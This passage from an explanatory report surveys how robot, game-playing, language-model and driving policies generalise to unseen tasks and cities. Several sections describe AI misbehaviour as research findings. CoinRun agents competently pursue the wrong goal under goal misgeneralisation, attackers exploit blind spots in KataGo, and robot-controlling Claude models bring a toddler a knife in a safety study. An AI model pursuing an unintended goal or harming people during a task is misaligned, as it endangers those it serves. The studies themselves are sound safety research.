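These intervals come from the total number of attempts, so they apply only to these five tasks. The uncertainty for other tasks is much greater, since the RoboGene policy's success rate ranged from 21% on a weighing task to 67% on a grilling task. If we treat the five tasks as a sample of similar ones, the interval for its average success rate widens to about 17% to 63%. The advantage over human-designed tasks is more certain, at roughly 13 to 30 percentage points, because the RoboGene policy did better on every task. The experiment is good evidence that more varied training tasks help, but even with them, a π0 policy failed in most attempts under changed conditions.

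Success rates for Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, a family of models released in July 2026, varied greatly between tasks. According to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, a humanoid with five-fingered hands unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts, screwed one in in 36% and tied a rubbish bag in 44%. Robots with simple grippers succeeded in 74% of attempts at general picking and placing and 90% at precise insertion. Many of the failures may therefore be due more to the difficulty of the movement than to any change in the surroundings.

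### The same models on wheels

If vision-language-action models have learned something general about following instructions, it should also help them with jobs other than moving objects. Salimpour and Hazara tested this in *Do Vision-Language-Action Foundation Models Generalize to Mobile Robot Navigation?* (November 2026). They trained five robot policies, including π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.6, to drive a small wheeled robot in simulation, then changed the conditions.

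GR00T's success rate stayed at roughly 70% or higher with new scenes, camera views, starting positions and target positions. But none of the five models generalised well to distances or angles absent from training, such as an instruction to move 2.5 metres. All had trouble with unfamiliar target objects, and none could find the Finnish flag, although one might have expected their pretraining on web images to help. GR00T did correctly match "the object to sit on" to a chair. Only π0.5 followed familiar targets in a new order, and it did not always finish the sequence.

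The researchers also ran GR00T on one physical robot without retraining it for that robot, and they show three trips, to a cone, a chair and a box. The trips demonstrate that a policy trained in simulation can work on a real robot. But they are weak evidence of reliability, because a robot that failed half the time would still complete three trips in a row about one time in eight.

The best policies for robot arms and wheeled robots now largely handle changes in lighting, background and image noise. With varied robot pretraining, they also cope fairly well with moderate changes in camera position and starting pose, and can do familiar household jobs in new homes, as π0.5 has done. They remain unreliable with unfamiliar kinds of object, targets far from their usual places, new combinations of familiar steps and different robot bodies. The criticism that policies memorise was largely right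 for the first ones to pass 95% on LIBERO. Newer policies have learned skills that carry over to new scenes, but much less often to new tasks.

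## Reinforcement learning and general-purpose agents in unseen tasks

Reinforcement learning researchers have studied how agents (policies acting in an environment) handle new tasks mostly in games, because a program can generate as many different levels or games as they want. They can then test whether training on enough of them produces an agent that can handle one it has never played.

### How many levels an agent needs

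Before about 2018, researchers usually tested game-playing agents on the same levels they had trained them on, so an agent could get a high score by memorising those levels. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to measure how much this mattered. The agent starts at the far left of each level and is rewarded only for getting past obstacles to a coin at the far right. A program builds each level from a number, so researchers can train agents on some levels and test them on others.

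Researchers at OpenAI trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 game levels. Agents trained on fewer than about 4,000 levels did much worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and some gap remained even with 16,000. Larger networks and random alterations to the images narrowed the gap.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe et al., 2019) introduced Procgen, a suite of 16 procedurally generated games. Agents typically needed to train on 500 to 1,000 levels of a game before they did reasonably well on new ones, and closing the gap between their scores on training levels and new levels took as many as 10,000. In several games, training on more levels also raised scores on the training levels, because what an agent learned on one level helped it on others.

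These results support the developers' view that variety in training makes skills more general. They also show that an agent can need a lot of variety even in a simple game, and even when the new levels come from the same distribution as the training levels.

### Randomised simulators and walking robots

A simulator can provide varied training for real robots too, but its physics and images never quite match reality. A walking policy trained in one simulator may depend on an exact friction value that real floors don't have. Domain randomisation avoids this by randomly changing the simulator's settings throughout training. Josh Tobin and colleagues popularised the method in a 2017 paper, reasoning that with enough variation, the real world would look to the network like another version of the simulator.

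Let μ stand for one set of simulator settings, such as ground friction, the robot's weight and the delay in its motors, and let p be the distribution from which training draws them. The goal is to find the policy π with the highest average score:

maximise E[R(π, μ)], with μ drawn from p

A policy that relies on one friction value performs well at that value and badly at others, so training across a range of values favours movements that work throughout the range. If real-world friction falls within or close to that range, the policy should need no further training.

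The method has worked especially well for four-legged robots. Joonho Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, trained a controller for the robot ANYmal entirely in simulation. They first trained a teacher policy that received exact information about the ground, including its shape and friction. A second policy learned to copy the teacher but received only recent readings from the robot's joints and motion sensors, so it had to infer the terrain from how its legs had just moved. The real robot then walked through mud, snow, thick vegetation and running water, although the simulation had included only rigid ground. In 2022 Takahiro Miki and colleagues added sensors that measure the terrain ahead, and ANYmal completed an hour-long hike in the Alps in about the time recommended for people.

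This is stronger evidence of generalisation than the Procgen results, because mud lies outside the training distribution. A likely explanation is that sinking into mud produces joint readings similar to those from slipping or catching a foot, and similar corrections help in each case.

Robot hands have been harder. In 2019 OpenAI trained one to turn a Rubik's Cube, using a version of domain randomisation that widened the range of settings as the policy improved. The hand kept working when researchers put a rubber glove on it or prodded it with a toy giraffe, but it solved only 60% of scrambles that needed 15 rotations and 20% of the hardest ones. In traffic, it is also hard to choose what to vary. A few dozen numbers describe the physics of a walking robot fairly well, but nobody has a comparable list for what other road users may do.

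### When an agent keeps its skill but pursues the wrong goal

An agent can keep its skills in a new environment but use them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) showed this with agents trained on the video game CoinRun. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the coin was placed elsewhere in testing, the agents still jumped over pits and avoided monsters, but they often went past the coin to the end of the level.

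In every training level, reaching the end and collecting the coin earned the same reward, so more practice on such levels could not favour one goal over the other. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent competently brings about an outcome nobody wanted. This differs from causal confusion, in which a policy responds to the wrong cue and may simply drive badly.

Ordinary tests of competence do not reveal the fault. Suppose one agent seeks the coin and another seeks the end of the level. On 1,000 new levels with the coin at the right, both could score 100%, with a generalisation gap of zero. Moving the coin would distinguish them only if the researchers counted coins collected. The agent with the wrong goal would still score very well on a measure of how often it survived to the end of the level.

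Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in even a small share of the training levels made the mistake much rarer. That is encouraging, but they knew to separate the coin from its usual position because they had designed the test around that difference. A driving policy might learn to move off when the cars around it do instead of when the light turns green, and most recordings would fit both rules.

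### DeepMind's agents in held-out games

In CoinRun every level has the same goal. DeepMind built XLand, a simulated 3D world, to vary the goals as well as the terrain, objects and other players. The agent receives its current goal as an input, such as standing near a purple cube while staying out of an opponent's sight. DeepMind's *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) reports that each agent in the final generation played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, for a total of 3.4 million distinct tasks.

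These agents earned some reward in every generated test task except a few that were impossible even for people. They could also take part in hand-designed games that were not in their training, such as hide and seek and capture the flag. However, earning some reward is a low standard, and the new games used the same physics and kinds of object as the training games.

AdA, a successor from 2023, provided a better test of learning because parts of each task were hidden. Touching two objects together might produce a third object or make both disappear, and the agent could find out only by trying. It had several attempts at each task, and training rewarded its performance across all of them, so it could benefit later from exploring in an early attempt. DeepMind did not adjust the network during the test, so the agent had to learn each task through its memory of earlier attempts, a process researchers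 call in-context learning. Training drew on as many as 25 billion tasks, and AdA adapted to new ones about as quickly as human players.

SIMA 2, an agent built on Google's language model Gemini, plays commercial video games from the screen. TechCrunch reported in 2025 that the first SIMA completed 31% of complex tasks, compared with 71% for people, and that SIMA 2 roughly doubled its predecessor's performance. *SIMA 2* (2025) also describes tests in two environments that were not used in the agent's training: ASKA, a game about a Viking settlement, and MineDojo, a set of tasks in Minecraft. SIMA 2 clearly outperformed SIMA 1 in both. DeepMind considers SIMA 2's initial ability to generalise close to that of a person new to these games.

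However, Gemini's pretraining very probably included many pages about how to play Minecraft, even though SIMA 2's game training excluded the game. The result shows that knowledge from text can help an agent act in a game it has never controlled. It is weaker evidence of how an agent would perform in a game for which no such text exists.

### How unusual play beats superhuman Go programs

KataGo, a leading Go program, learned through self-play, in which copies of a policy play each other. Researchers now use self-play for driving as well. KataGo plays far better than any human, but in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported a way to beat it more than 97% of the time.

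Researchers used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. The attacker learned to place a small group of stones where KataGo would surround it with a ring, and then to surround the ring gradually. KataGo left the ring undefended until it was too late to save it. The attacker was not a strong player in general, and amateurs could beat it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and used it without computer help to win 14 of 15 games against a top program.

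KataGo had trained on tens of millions of self-play games, but these included few such positions because competent players rarely get into them. A program can therefore be superhuman on average and still have a weakness that a person could exploit after some study.

Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). KataGo's developers had trained one version on positions from the attack. The researchers trained another against a series of new attackers, and built a third with a different kind of network. Some of the defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers won 91% of games against the first version, 81% against the second and 78% against the third.

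Critics can fairly cite this as evidence that fixing known failures may leave similar ones in place. It is weaker evidence about how often a driverless car would fail, because ordinary road users do not make millions of attempts to find a situation that makes it fail.

### New games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released by the ARC Prize foundation in March 2026, tests language models on turn-based games that are meant to be new to them. The agent isn't told the rules or the goal and has to work out both by acting. The games require only basic ideas, such as objects and counting, and people can solve all of them. The score compares the number of actions an agent needs on each level with a human baseline (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Actions spent exploring count too, so an agent that finds the solution only after a long search gets little credit.

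OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 both scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in the spring, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% by July, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called "scandalous" for a model so good at mathematics and coding. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the September results, and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports those released in December.

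| Model | Date, 2026 | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 | Spring | Below 1% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. Another kind also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed in July that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game once it kept its reasoning, whereas no leading model had got past the first level with the standard harness.

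Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, criticised the 99.9% figure on these grounds. The objection is fair if someone presents the score as a property of the model alone. But keeping a record of earlier reasoning does not give the model the rules of a game, and a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play badly. The higher scores are the relevant ones for judging whether a complete machine can learn something new, provided the harness contains no knowledge of the games. NVIDIA (2026) reported an even larger effect from its own agent software, which raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%.

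GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that it wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules, in its own shorthand, and used them to plan. These rules are a world model in the sense of the third position, although Dreamer 4's world model is a network that predicts images. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) accepted reports that the system was "a genuine advance" and felt vindicated because he had long argued for symbolic models of this kind. But he called the ability's robustness the key unknown and expected many problems in open-ended real tasks.

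### Language models controlling robots

Controlling a robot is one such test, because language models are trained mostly on text and images. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes an experiment in which leading models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes, from which it could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested in ten new scenes with a different room, lighting, layout and task details, such as another melody to play on a toy piano.

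GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 41 for GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra succeeded in every episode of playing the piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a moving cart, and every model succeeded in every navigation episode. Those four tasks account for 40 of Astra's successes, and it succeeded in only 21 of 60 episodes (35%) on the other six. The models handled new melodies and sums far better than floppy clothes. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher in 90 episodes, and no laundry ended up in the washing machine.

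Other tests found the same weakness. *VICTR* (2026) includes a pilot study in which GPT-6 Astra controlled two real robot arms. It concluded that Astra planned well but that robot-specific policies were still better at the physical movements. A Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, says that four general models beat robot policies at following instructions and understanding space on the simulated RoboColiseum benchmark, but all four trailed a dedicated policy at general manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. It lifted the pot properly only when the instruction mentioned the handles, even though its training data presumably described pot handles many thousands of times.

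Results also depend on how much of the movement the language model has to produce. Anthropic found that models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a pretrained controller. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 109 of 120 attempts on four humanoid tasks, such as bending to pick something up. It had access to about 100 demonstrations of each task, and a separate controller for each task carried out its commands 50 times a second. Those controllers had already learned to handle much of what makes a humanoid hard to operate.

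Progress is fast enough that these limits may not last. Playground, a company that evaluates robot policies, tracks five benchmarks in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). The share of tasks on which the leading policy succeeds in at least four out of five attempts rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% by November. General language models now rank first and second on Playground's index, although most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

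Good behaviour may transfer less well than skill. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first described in text and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. In text, the models nearly always acted safely and honestly. With the robot, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the rate does not show how often this would happen in homes in general, and they attribute many of the failures to models misunderstanding their surroundings. Still, a test in text alone would have missed the danger, much as a CoinRun test with the coin in its usual place would not reveal that an agent had learned the wrong goal.

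### General skill or wide training data

These models' scores could be due to the breadth of their training data rather than an ability to generalise. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) suggested in March that gains on the earlier, non-interactive ARC tests may come mostly from training on huge numbers of synthetic puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) argued that leading models' reasoning was still limited by the knowledge their training covered. Training on synthetic games may also have helped with ARC-AGI-3, where the best standard score rose from below 1% to over 60% within six months of the launch. Its main test games are not public, but developers can study the published examples and generate others like them.

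However, wide training cannot supply the rules of a particular hidden game, so the model has to discover them for itself. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 &amp; 3 Agents*, describes a system built on an open model that scored 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3's public competition leaderboard without training any weights on the test games. Its agents tried a few actions at a time, guessed at a rule, tested the guess, and saved both confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files. Wide training can teach a model to investigate in this way, as AdA's billions of generated tasks did on a smaller scale.

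The two explanations conflict less than they seem to. The scaling view predicts that wide enough training will produce methods that work on new problems, and ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that it can. How far those methods generalise is less certain, because only the companies know what their models were trained on. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones. The first scores will be the most informative, because developers will not yet have had time to practise on similar tasks.

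The larger difficulty for cars is that learning on the spot requires time and mistakes. In ARC-AGI-3, nothing happens until the agent moves, and a wasted move only lowers its score. AdA had several attempts at each task, and the humanoid's controllers had five practice episodes. A car at an unfamiliar junction has a few seconds and one attempt. ANYmal walked through mud under a similar constraint, but its designers could simulate most of the ways the ground can affect a foot.

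## Driving models moved to cities they were not trained on

Academic researchers have tested small driving models in new cities and published the failures, while companies have driven much larger models through hundreds of cities but published few figures.

### From Boston to Singapore and back

Naeinian and colleagues at New York University started with an existing planner called LAW, whose image network was already trained to label everyday photographs. They trained one copy on recordings from Boston and another on recordings from Singapore, then tested both copies in both cities.

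| Trained in | Tested in | Average path error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Boston | 0.60 m | 0.32% |
| Boston | Singapore | 5.86 m | 6.19% |
| Singapore | Singapore | 0.87 m | 0.58% |
| Singapore | Boston | 1.11 m | 0.62% |

Moving LAW from Boston to Singapore multiplied its path error by almost ten and its collision rate by about nineteen. Moving it the other way multiplied the path error by only 1.28. LAW includes a simple world model that learns to predict how a scene will change, but this did not prevent the failure in Singapore.

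The ratio of 1.28 slightly understates the difficulty of the second move, from Singapore to Boston, because it compares the Singapore-trained planner's error in Boston with its own error in Singapore, which seems to be the harder city. The Boston-trained planner had an error of 0.60 metres in Boston, and the Singapore-trained planner's error there was nearly twice as large. In Singapore, the Boston-trained planner's error was almost seven times that of the Singapore-trained planner.

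Naeinian and colleagues suggest that planners trained on right-hand traffic learn habits that don't fit Singapore. But a planner trained in Singapore also has to change sides, so the side of the road can't by itself explain why transfer is harder in one direction. The Boston planner's path in Singapore was already 3.55 metres off after one second. A car in city traffic can hardly move that far sideways in a second, so much of the error was probably in the planned speed.

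The researchers repeated the test with other image networks, making 19 versions of the planner in all. In seven of them, the copy trained in Singapore had the larger error in the unfamiliar city. The researchers trained each version only once, so some of the difference between the two directions may be due to chance in training.

### How pretraining cut the error

Most of the other image networks were pretrained by self-supervision, which means they learned from images without human labels. I-JEPA, for example, is a version of LeCun's JEPA for still images and learns by predicting hidden parts of an image. To do this well on a street scene, a network has to represent things like the course of the road. Labelling photographs requires less of this, so a network pretrained on labels may learn cues that work only in Boston when it is then trained on two hours of driving there.

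The best result came from a small I-JEPA network that the researchers pretrained on driving images and kept fixed while training the rest of the planner. The planner's error was 0.79 metres in Boston and 0.95 metres in Singapore, a ratio of 1.20, and its collision rate was lower in Singapore.

The other results cast doubt on the Boston-trained planner's low error in Singapore. The same design trained on Singapore recordings had a much higher error there, 2.50 metres, which suggests that the Singapore training run went wrong. When the same pretraining used square images instead of wide ones, the error after the move from Boston was 4.05 metres. Of the 12 versions pretrained on driving images, ten had errors between 3.50 and 4.10 metres in Singapore, which is better than 5.86 metres but still about the width of a traffic lane.

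The paper's appendix also gives the best network's error in Boston as 1.38 metres, not 0.79. With that figure the ratio would be 0.69, meaning that the planner did better in the new city than in the one it was trained on. A large network with no pretraining, trained on Singapore recordings, had an error of 0.68 metres in Boston.

Singapore may also not have been entirely new to the system. The images for pretraining came from nuScenes, the same public collection as the driving recordings, which covers both cities. The paper does not say that the researchers left out the Singapore images. If they didn't, the image network had already been trained on pictures of Singapore's streets, though not on how anyone drove there. The result would still be useful, because images are easier to collect than recordings of good driving, but it would not be zero-shot for the whole system.

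These open-loop tests are good evidence that a planner trained on two hours of driving in one city can fail badly in another, but weak evidence that any particular kind of pretraining prevents this.

### Four cities with replayed traffic

Naeinian and colleagues ran a second test on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recordings in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. As *DRIFT* (2026) explains, NAVSIM moves the car along its planned path using a model of the vehicle, but the recorded traffic does not respond. The score for each scene is

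score = N × D × (5P + 5T + 2C)/12

N measures whether the car avoids collisions that would be its fault, and D whether it stays on the road. Because they multiply everything else, a bad failure on either can reduce the score to zero. P stands for progress, T for keeping a safe time gap and C for comfort. These are the average scores, out of 100, for a planner called TransFuser with an ordinary image network:

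| Trained in | Hours of training data | Las Vegas | Boston | Pittsburgh | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four cities | 100 | 88.4 | 81.4 | 75.7 | 59.9 |
| Las Vegas | 73 | 89.2 | 67.0 | 55.1 | 45.3 |
| Boston | 12 | 75.3 | 73.3 | 53.6 | 41.5 |
| Pittsburgh | 10 | 68.8 | 55.3 | 52.9 | 43.0 |
| Singapore | 6 | 57.9 | 45.5 | 43.4 | 41.0 |

The planner trained on twelve hours of data from Boston scored 32 points lower in Singapore than in Boston. That drop alone doesn't show a large generalisation gap, because the planner trained on six hours from Singapore had about the same score there, not a higher one. The planner trained on 73 hours from Las Vegas scored higher in Singapore than the one trained there. Training on all four cities raised the Singapore score to 59.9, even though 94% of the recordings came from the other three cities.

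On this benchmark, the models fell short mainly because they had too little training data, and much of the data they needed didn't have to be local. This fits the developers' argument for broad training, although the test can't separate the effect of more recordings from that of more cities. Singapore's test set also has only 13 recorded drives.

Self-supervised pretraining helped much less here than in the open-loop test. The reported gain was up to 4%, mainly in a version of the planner without lidar. Each version was trained only once, so a gain of that size could be partly due to chance.

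### German streets recorded by drone

In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five planners in places none of them had trained on. The planners had been trained or tuned on nuPlan, the collection of American and Singaporean drives that NAVSIM is built on. The 1,182 new scenes came from drone recordings in Munich, Stuttgart, Berlin, Sindelfingen and San Francisco. A drone records pedestrians that a car's sensors would miss, such as those behind a parked van, so a simulated car can't get through a scene just because the recording left out people in its way.

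The test was closed-loop. Each planner received a detailed map and the positions of other road users instead of camera images, so the look of unfamiliar buildings could not affect its driving. In the results below, the other road users repeated their recorded movements.

| Planner | Method | Score in nuPlan cities | Score in new cities | Progress compared with the human | New scenes with no at-fault collision |
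|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | Imitation | 84.3 | 34.0 | 36% | 86% |
| PLUTO | Imitation, then rules | 92.9 | 36.7 | 39% | 89% |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.9 | 37.5 | 49% | 79% |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules | 92.8 | 48.1 | 50% | 89% |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 93.9 | 72.6 | 83% | 89% |

Four of the five planners performed almost equally well on nuPlan, but CaRL did far better than the others in the new cities. The results suggest that the training method explains the difference. CaRL was trained in simulation with a reward that depended on progress, safety and comfort, while the imitation planners learned to match human paths. All five had a map of each new city, so a missing map can't explain the failures.

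That conclusion needs some care because CaRL was trained on a reward that resembles the benchmark's score, and it was the only reinforcement learning planner in the comparison. It was also no safer than PDM-Closed, which uses hand-written rules. Both caused a collision in about 11% of the 15-second scenes, a rate far too high for real roads. CaRL scored higher because it kept moving, while PDM-Closed often waited. When the other vehicles could react, CaRL caused collisions in 16% of scenes and PDM-Closed in 10%.

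PLUTO's score rose from 36.7 to 63.0 when other vehicles could react to it, so some of its apparent failure came from traffic that did not react. Canevaro and colleagues had also relaxed several scoring limits for the new scenes. For example, a car could stray up to 3 metres off the drivable area before it counted as a violation, instead of 0.3 metres. They relaxed the limits because the recorded human drivers scored only about 65 under the original ones. Under the new limits, those drivers scored 91. Because the new limits were looser, the comparison with nuPlan probably understates how much worse the planners became.

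The study cannot establish which feature of the new cities caused the models' poor performance. The scenes have unfamiliar road layouts, different driving habits, and far more pedestrians and cyclists. PlanTF and Diffusion Planner did almost as badly in San Francisco, so a change of country isn't the whole explanation. The averages also depend heavily on Sindelfingen, a small city where Mercedes-Benz has a large site and several of the researchers work. It supplied 41% of the scenes, and PLUTO scored just 11.9 there.

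A separate test in the familiar nuPlan cities supports the explanation based on practice. The researchers disturbed the cars' steering and acceleration for about half a second at a time. At the strongest setting, PlanTF's score fell from 84.3 to 42.7, while CaRL's fell only from 93.9 to 87.1. Diffusion Planner sometimes drifted out of its lane into oncoming traffic. This is the compounding-error problem that critics describe, and CaRL, which had practised recovering from its own mistakes, largely avoided it.

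### Practising on the map of a new city

A planner can also be trained for a new city before it drives there. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) introduces NOMAD, a method that does this with only a map and some basic traffic information.

They first trained a policy to copy human drivers in 3,200 nine-second scenes from Boston, or eight hours in total. NOMAD then placed simulated cars on a map of Singapore and gave each a destination. Copies of the same policy drove all the cars, as in KataGo's self-play. A car earned 1 point for reaching its destination and lost 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. With only this reward, a policy might learn to drive in ways no person would, so the training maximised

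average reward − λ × D(π₀, π)

Here π₀ is the original Boston policy and π is the new one. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows when the new policy stops using actions that were likely under the old one. The constant λ, set at 0.08, controls how strongly training discourages this. The policy could therefore keep its human habits except where changing them helped enough on Singapore's roads.

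The researchers tested the policies on 800 recorded Singapore scenes. A run succeeded if the car came within two metres of its destination in nine seconds.

| Policy | Success in Singapore |
|---|---|
| Keeps a constant speed and direction | 19% |
| Copies Boston drivers | 42% |
| Copies Boston drivers, tested on a mirrored map | 44% |
| Copies Singapore drivers | 55% |
| Copies Boston drivers, then practises on the Singapore map | 87–94% |

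Mirroring the map puts traffic on the same side as in Boston, but it barely helped. Leaving the road was the more common problem. The car left the road and failed to reach its destination in 36% of runs before the practice and in 0.9% afterwards. The project page for *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* shows one such case, in which the Boston policy slowly drifts off one of Singapore's narrower roads.

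The policy that copied Singapore drivers scored only 55%, about the same as the Boston policy achieved in Boston. Moving to a new city therefore lowered performance by roughly 13 percentage points, and most of the remaining failures came from imitating so few recordings. Self-play in Singapore corrected both problems, while self-play in Boston improved driving in Singapore much less. Adding 3,200 recordings of Singapore drivers to the self-play helped only modestly more.

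The planners in Canevaro and colleagues' study also received local maps as input while driving, and most still failed. The improvement in Wang and colleagues' study came from practising on the map beforehand. Another method, *RoCA*, stores typical traffic situations with suitable paths and uses them to estimate a path in an unfamiliar scene. Its developers report better driving in new cities, with or without training data from those cities.

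NOMAD's test was much easier than real driving. A typical scene had three vehicles, and the policy received their exact positions instead of camera images. All the Singapore scenes came from one district, so the policy practised on the road network where the researchers tested it. A run also counted as a success if the car hit something and then reached its destination. Wang and colleagues say their results do not show that the policy is ready for the road, and that maps leave out local driving culture. The policy trained on the new city's map, so its final score is not a zero-shot result. The score is evidence that a developer may be able to replace many local recordings with a map and simulated practice.

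### Wayve, Nuro and Waabi on public roads

Three companies have reported zero-shot driving with real vehicles. Wayve (2026) announced that it had driven zero-shot in more than 500 cities across Europe, North America and Japan in one year. Sriram (2026) reported for Reuters that Nuro, an American company that licenses self-driving software, had begun tests in Tokyo. Waabi moved its software from a Peterbilt truck to a Volvo.

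| Company | What it reported | Safety driver | Interventions | What "zero-shot" meant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wayve | Drives in over 500 cities | Yes, in the 90 cities it described in detail | No figures | No tuning for each city |
| Nuro | Tests on public roads in Tokyo | Yes | No figures | No training on Japanese driving data |
| Waabi | Drives in a new model of truck | Not stated | None, over an unstated distance | No data from the new truck and no tuning |

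*Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025), Wayve's account of the first 90 cities, gives the most detail. One model drove for more than 10,000 hours under supervision, half of them in dense urban areas, without detailed maps or tuning for any region. That is a wider test of new places than any academic study has run. However, only 14% of the cities, about 13 of the 90, were completely absent from Wayve's earlier data. For another 47%, Wayve had a little data from carmakers or other fleets, and its own test cars had already driven in the remaining 38% or so.

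Press reports have made the claim sound stronger. According to City AM's *Wayve*, the company tested in more than 500 cities without first collecting local data, which isn't true of many of the first 90. The Next Web's *Uber, Wayve, and Nissan are bringing robotaxis to Tokyo* uses more careful wording, "without prior city-specific tuning". A city can also be new to a model that has trained elsewhere in the same country. Wayve mentions the back streets of Yokohama, for example, but it collects training data in neighbouring Tokyo.

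Autonomous Vehicle International reported that Wayve used 500 hours of American recordings, collected in only eight weeks, to make its British system perform nearly as well in the United States as it did in Britain. This suggests that the system had performed noticeably worse in the United States before the extra training.

Wayve could show how much worse its newer model is in unfamiliar places by comparing how often safety drivers took over in the three groups of cities. Without those figures, readers can't tell whether the 10,000 hours of driving included a hundred interventions or ten thousand.

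Nuro's claim is the strictest of the three, since Tokyo differs from American cities in its traffic rules and road signs as well as its streets. It is also the hardest to reconcile with the company's other statements. Nuro announced in *Going Global* (2025), eleven months before the Tokyo tests, that it was sending cars to Japan to collect data for improving its model. An undated Nuro page also describes continuous training on "newly gathered Japanese road data". Nuro may have kept those recordings out of the version it tested, and it told Reuters that it planned to add Japanese data later. To resolve this, it would need to explain which recordings it used to train each version.

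Nuro's system had no Japanese training data, but Sriram reports that engineers prepared by testing it on a closed course in Las Vegas, in simulation and in "shadow mode", where the software makes decisions without controlling the car. This testing fits the usual definition of zero-shot, provided the engineers didn't use the results to tune the system.

Waabi tested transfer to a new vehicle and does not claim that the Volvo drove in a new region. The result matters to a company that wants to sell software to several truck makers, but it has little bearing on whether a policy can drive in an unfamiliar city. According to Raptor Group's *Waabi scales autonomous driving beyond highways with AI-powered trucks*, Waabi's Peterbilt tests in Texas carry a human safety observer, so the Volvo probably did too. Waabi says the Volvo needed no human intervention from its first mile. If it drove 300 miles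 without one, the true rate could still be as high as one intervention every 100 miles.

Waymo makes no such claim about Tokyo. Drivers from its partner, the taxi company Nihon Kotsu, have operated its cars there since April 2025 to collect the data it needs to adapt its system to the city. Waymo plans to open a driverless service there in 2027, according to *Opening our doors to Tokyo riders in 2027*. Waymo has to meet a much higher standard than the other three did in their tests, because no one in the car will be able to correct a mistake.

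### Why small models and commercial ones may differ

The most obvious difference is the amount of training data. Naeinian and colleagues' open-loop planners learned from about two hours of driving per city. Wayve's test drives alone lasted about 5,000 times as long, and its training data is larger still. On NAVSIM, training on 100 hours of mixed data instead of six hours of local data raised the Singapore score by nearly half.

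Variety in the training data probably also matters, as the developers argue. Wayve's cars collect data in London and Tokyo, where traffic drives on the left, and in Stuttgart and the San Francisco Bay Area, where it drives on the right. A model trained on all four has to learn that the side of the road depends on the place, so Singapore should be more familiar to it than to a planner trained only in Boston. Jaiswal's study of prediction in Miami and Austin also found a benefit from mixed training data, though much of that data was local.

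The academic studies mostly test whether a model trained in one or a few cities can drive in another, and often it can't. The companies want to know whether training in many cities leaves few places that are truly unfamiliar. That could be true even if models trained in only a few cities transfer poorly. If a planner trained on two hours of driving fails in Singapore, that is not evidence that Wayve's model would fail there.

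The commercial drives don't refute the academic results either, because companies and researchers count failures differently. In a benchmark, a planner can drive off the road, and the test records the failure. On a public road, a safety driver prevents the same failure, and readers learn of it only if the company reports the intervention. Real traffic is a harder and more realistic test than NAVSIM or nuPlan, but Wayve and Nuro have published only that their cars drove in these cities, not how often a person had to help.

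## Crash rates of driverless fleets

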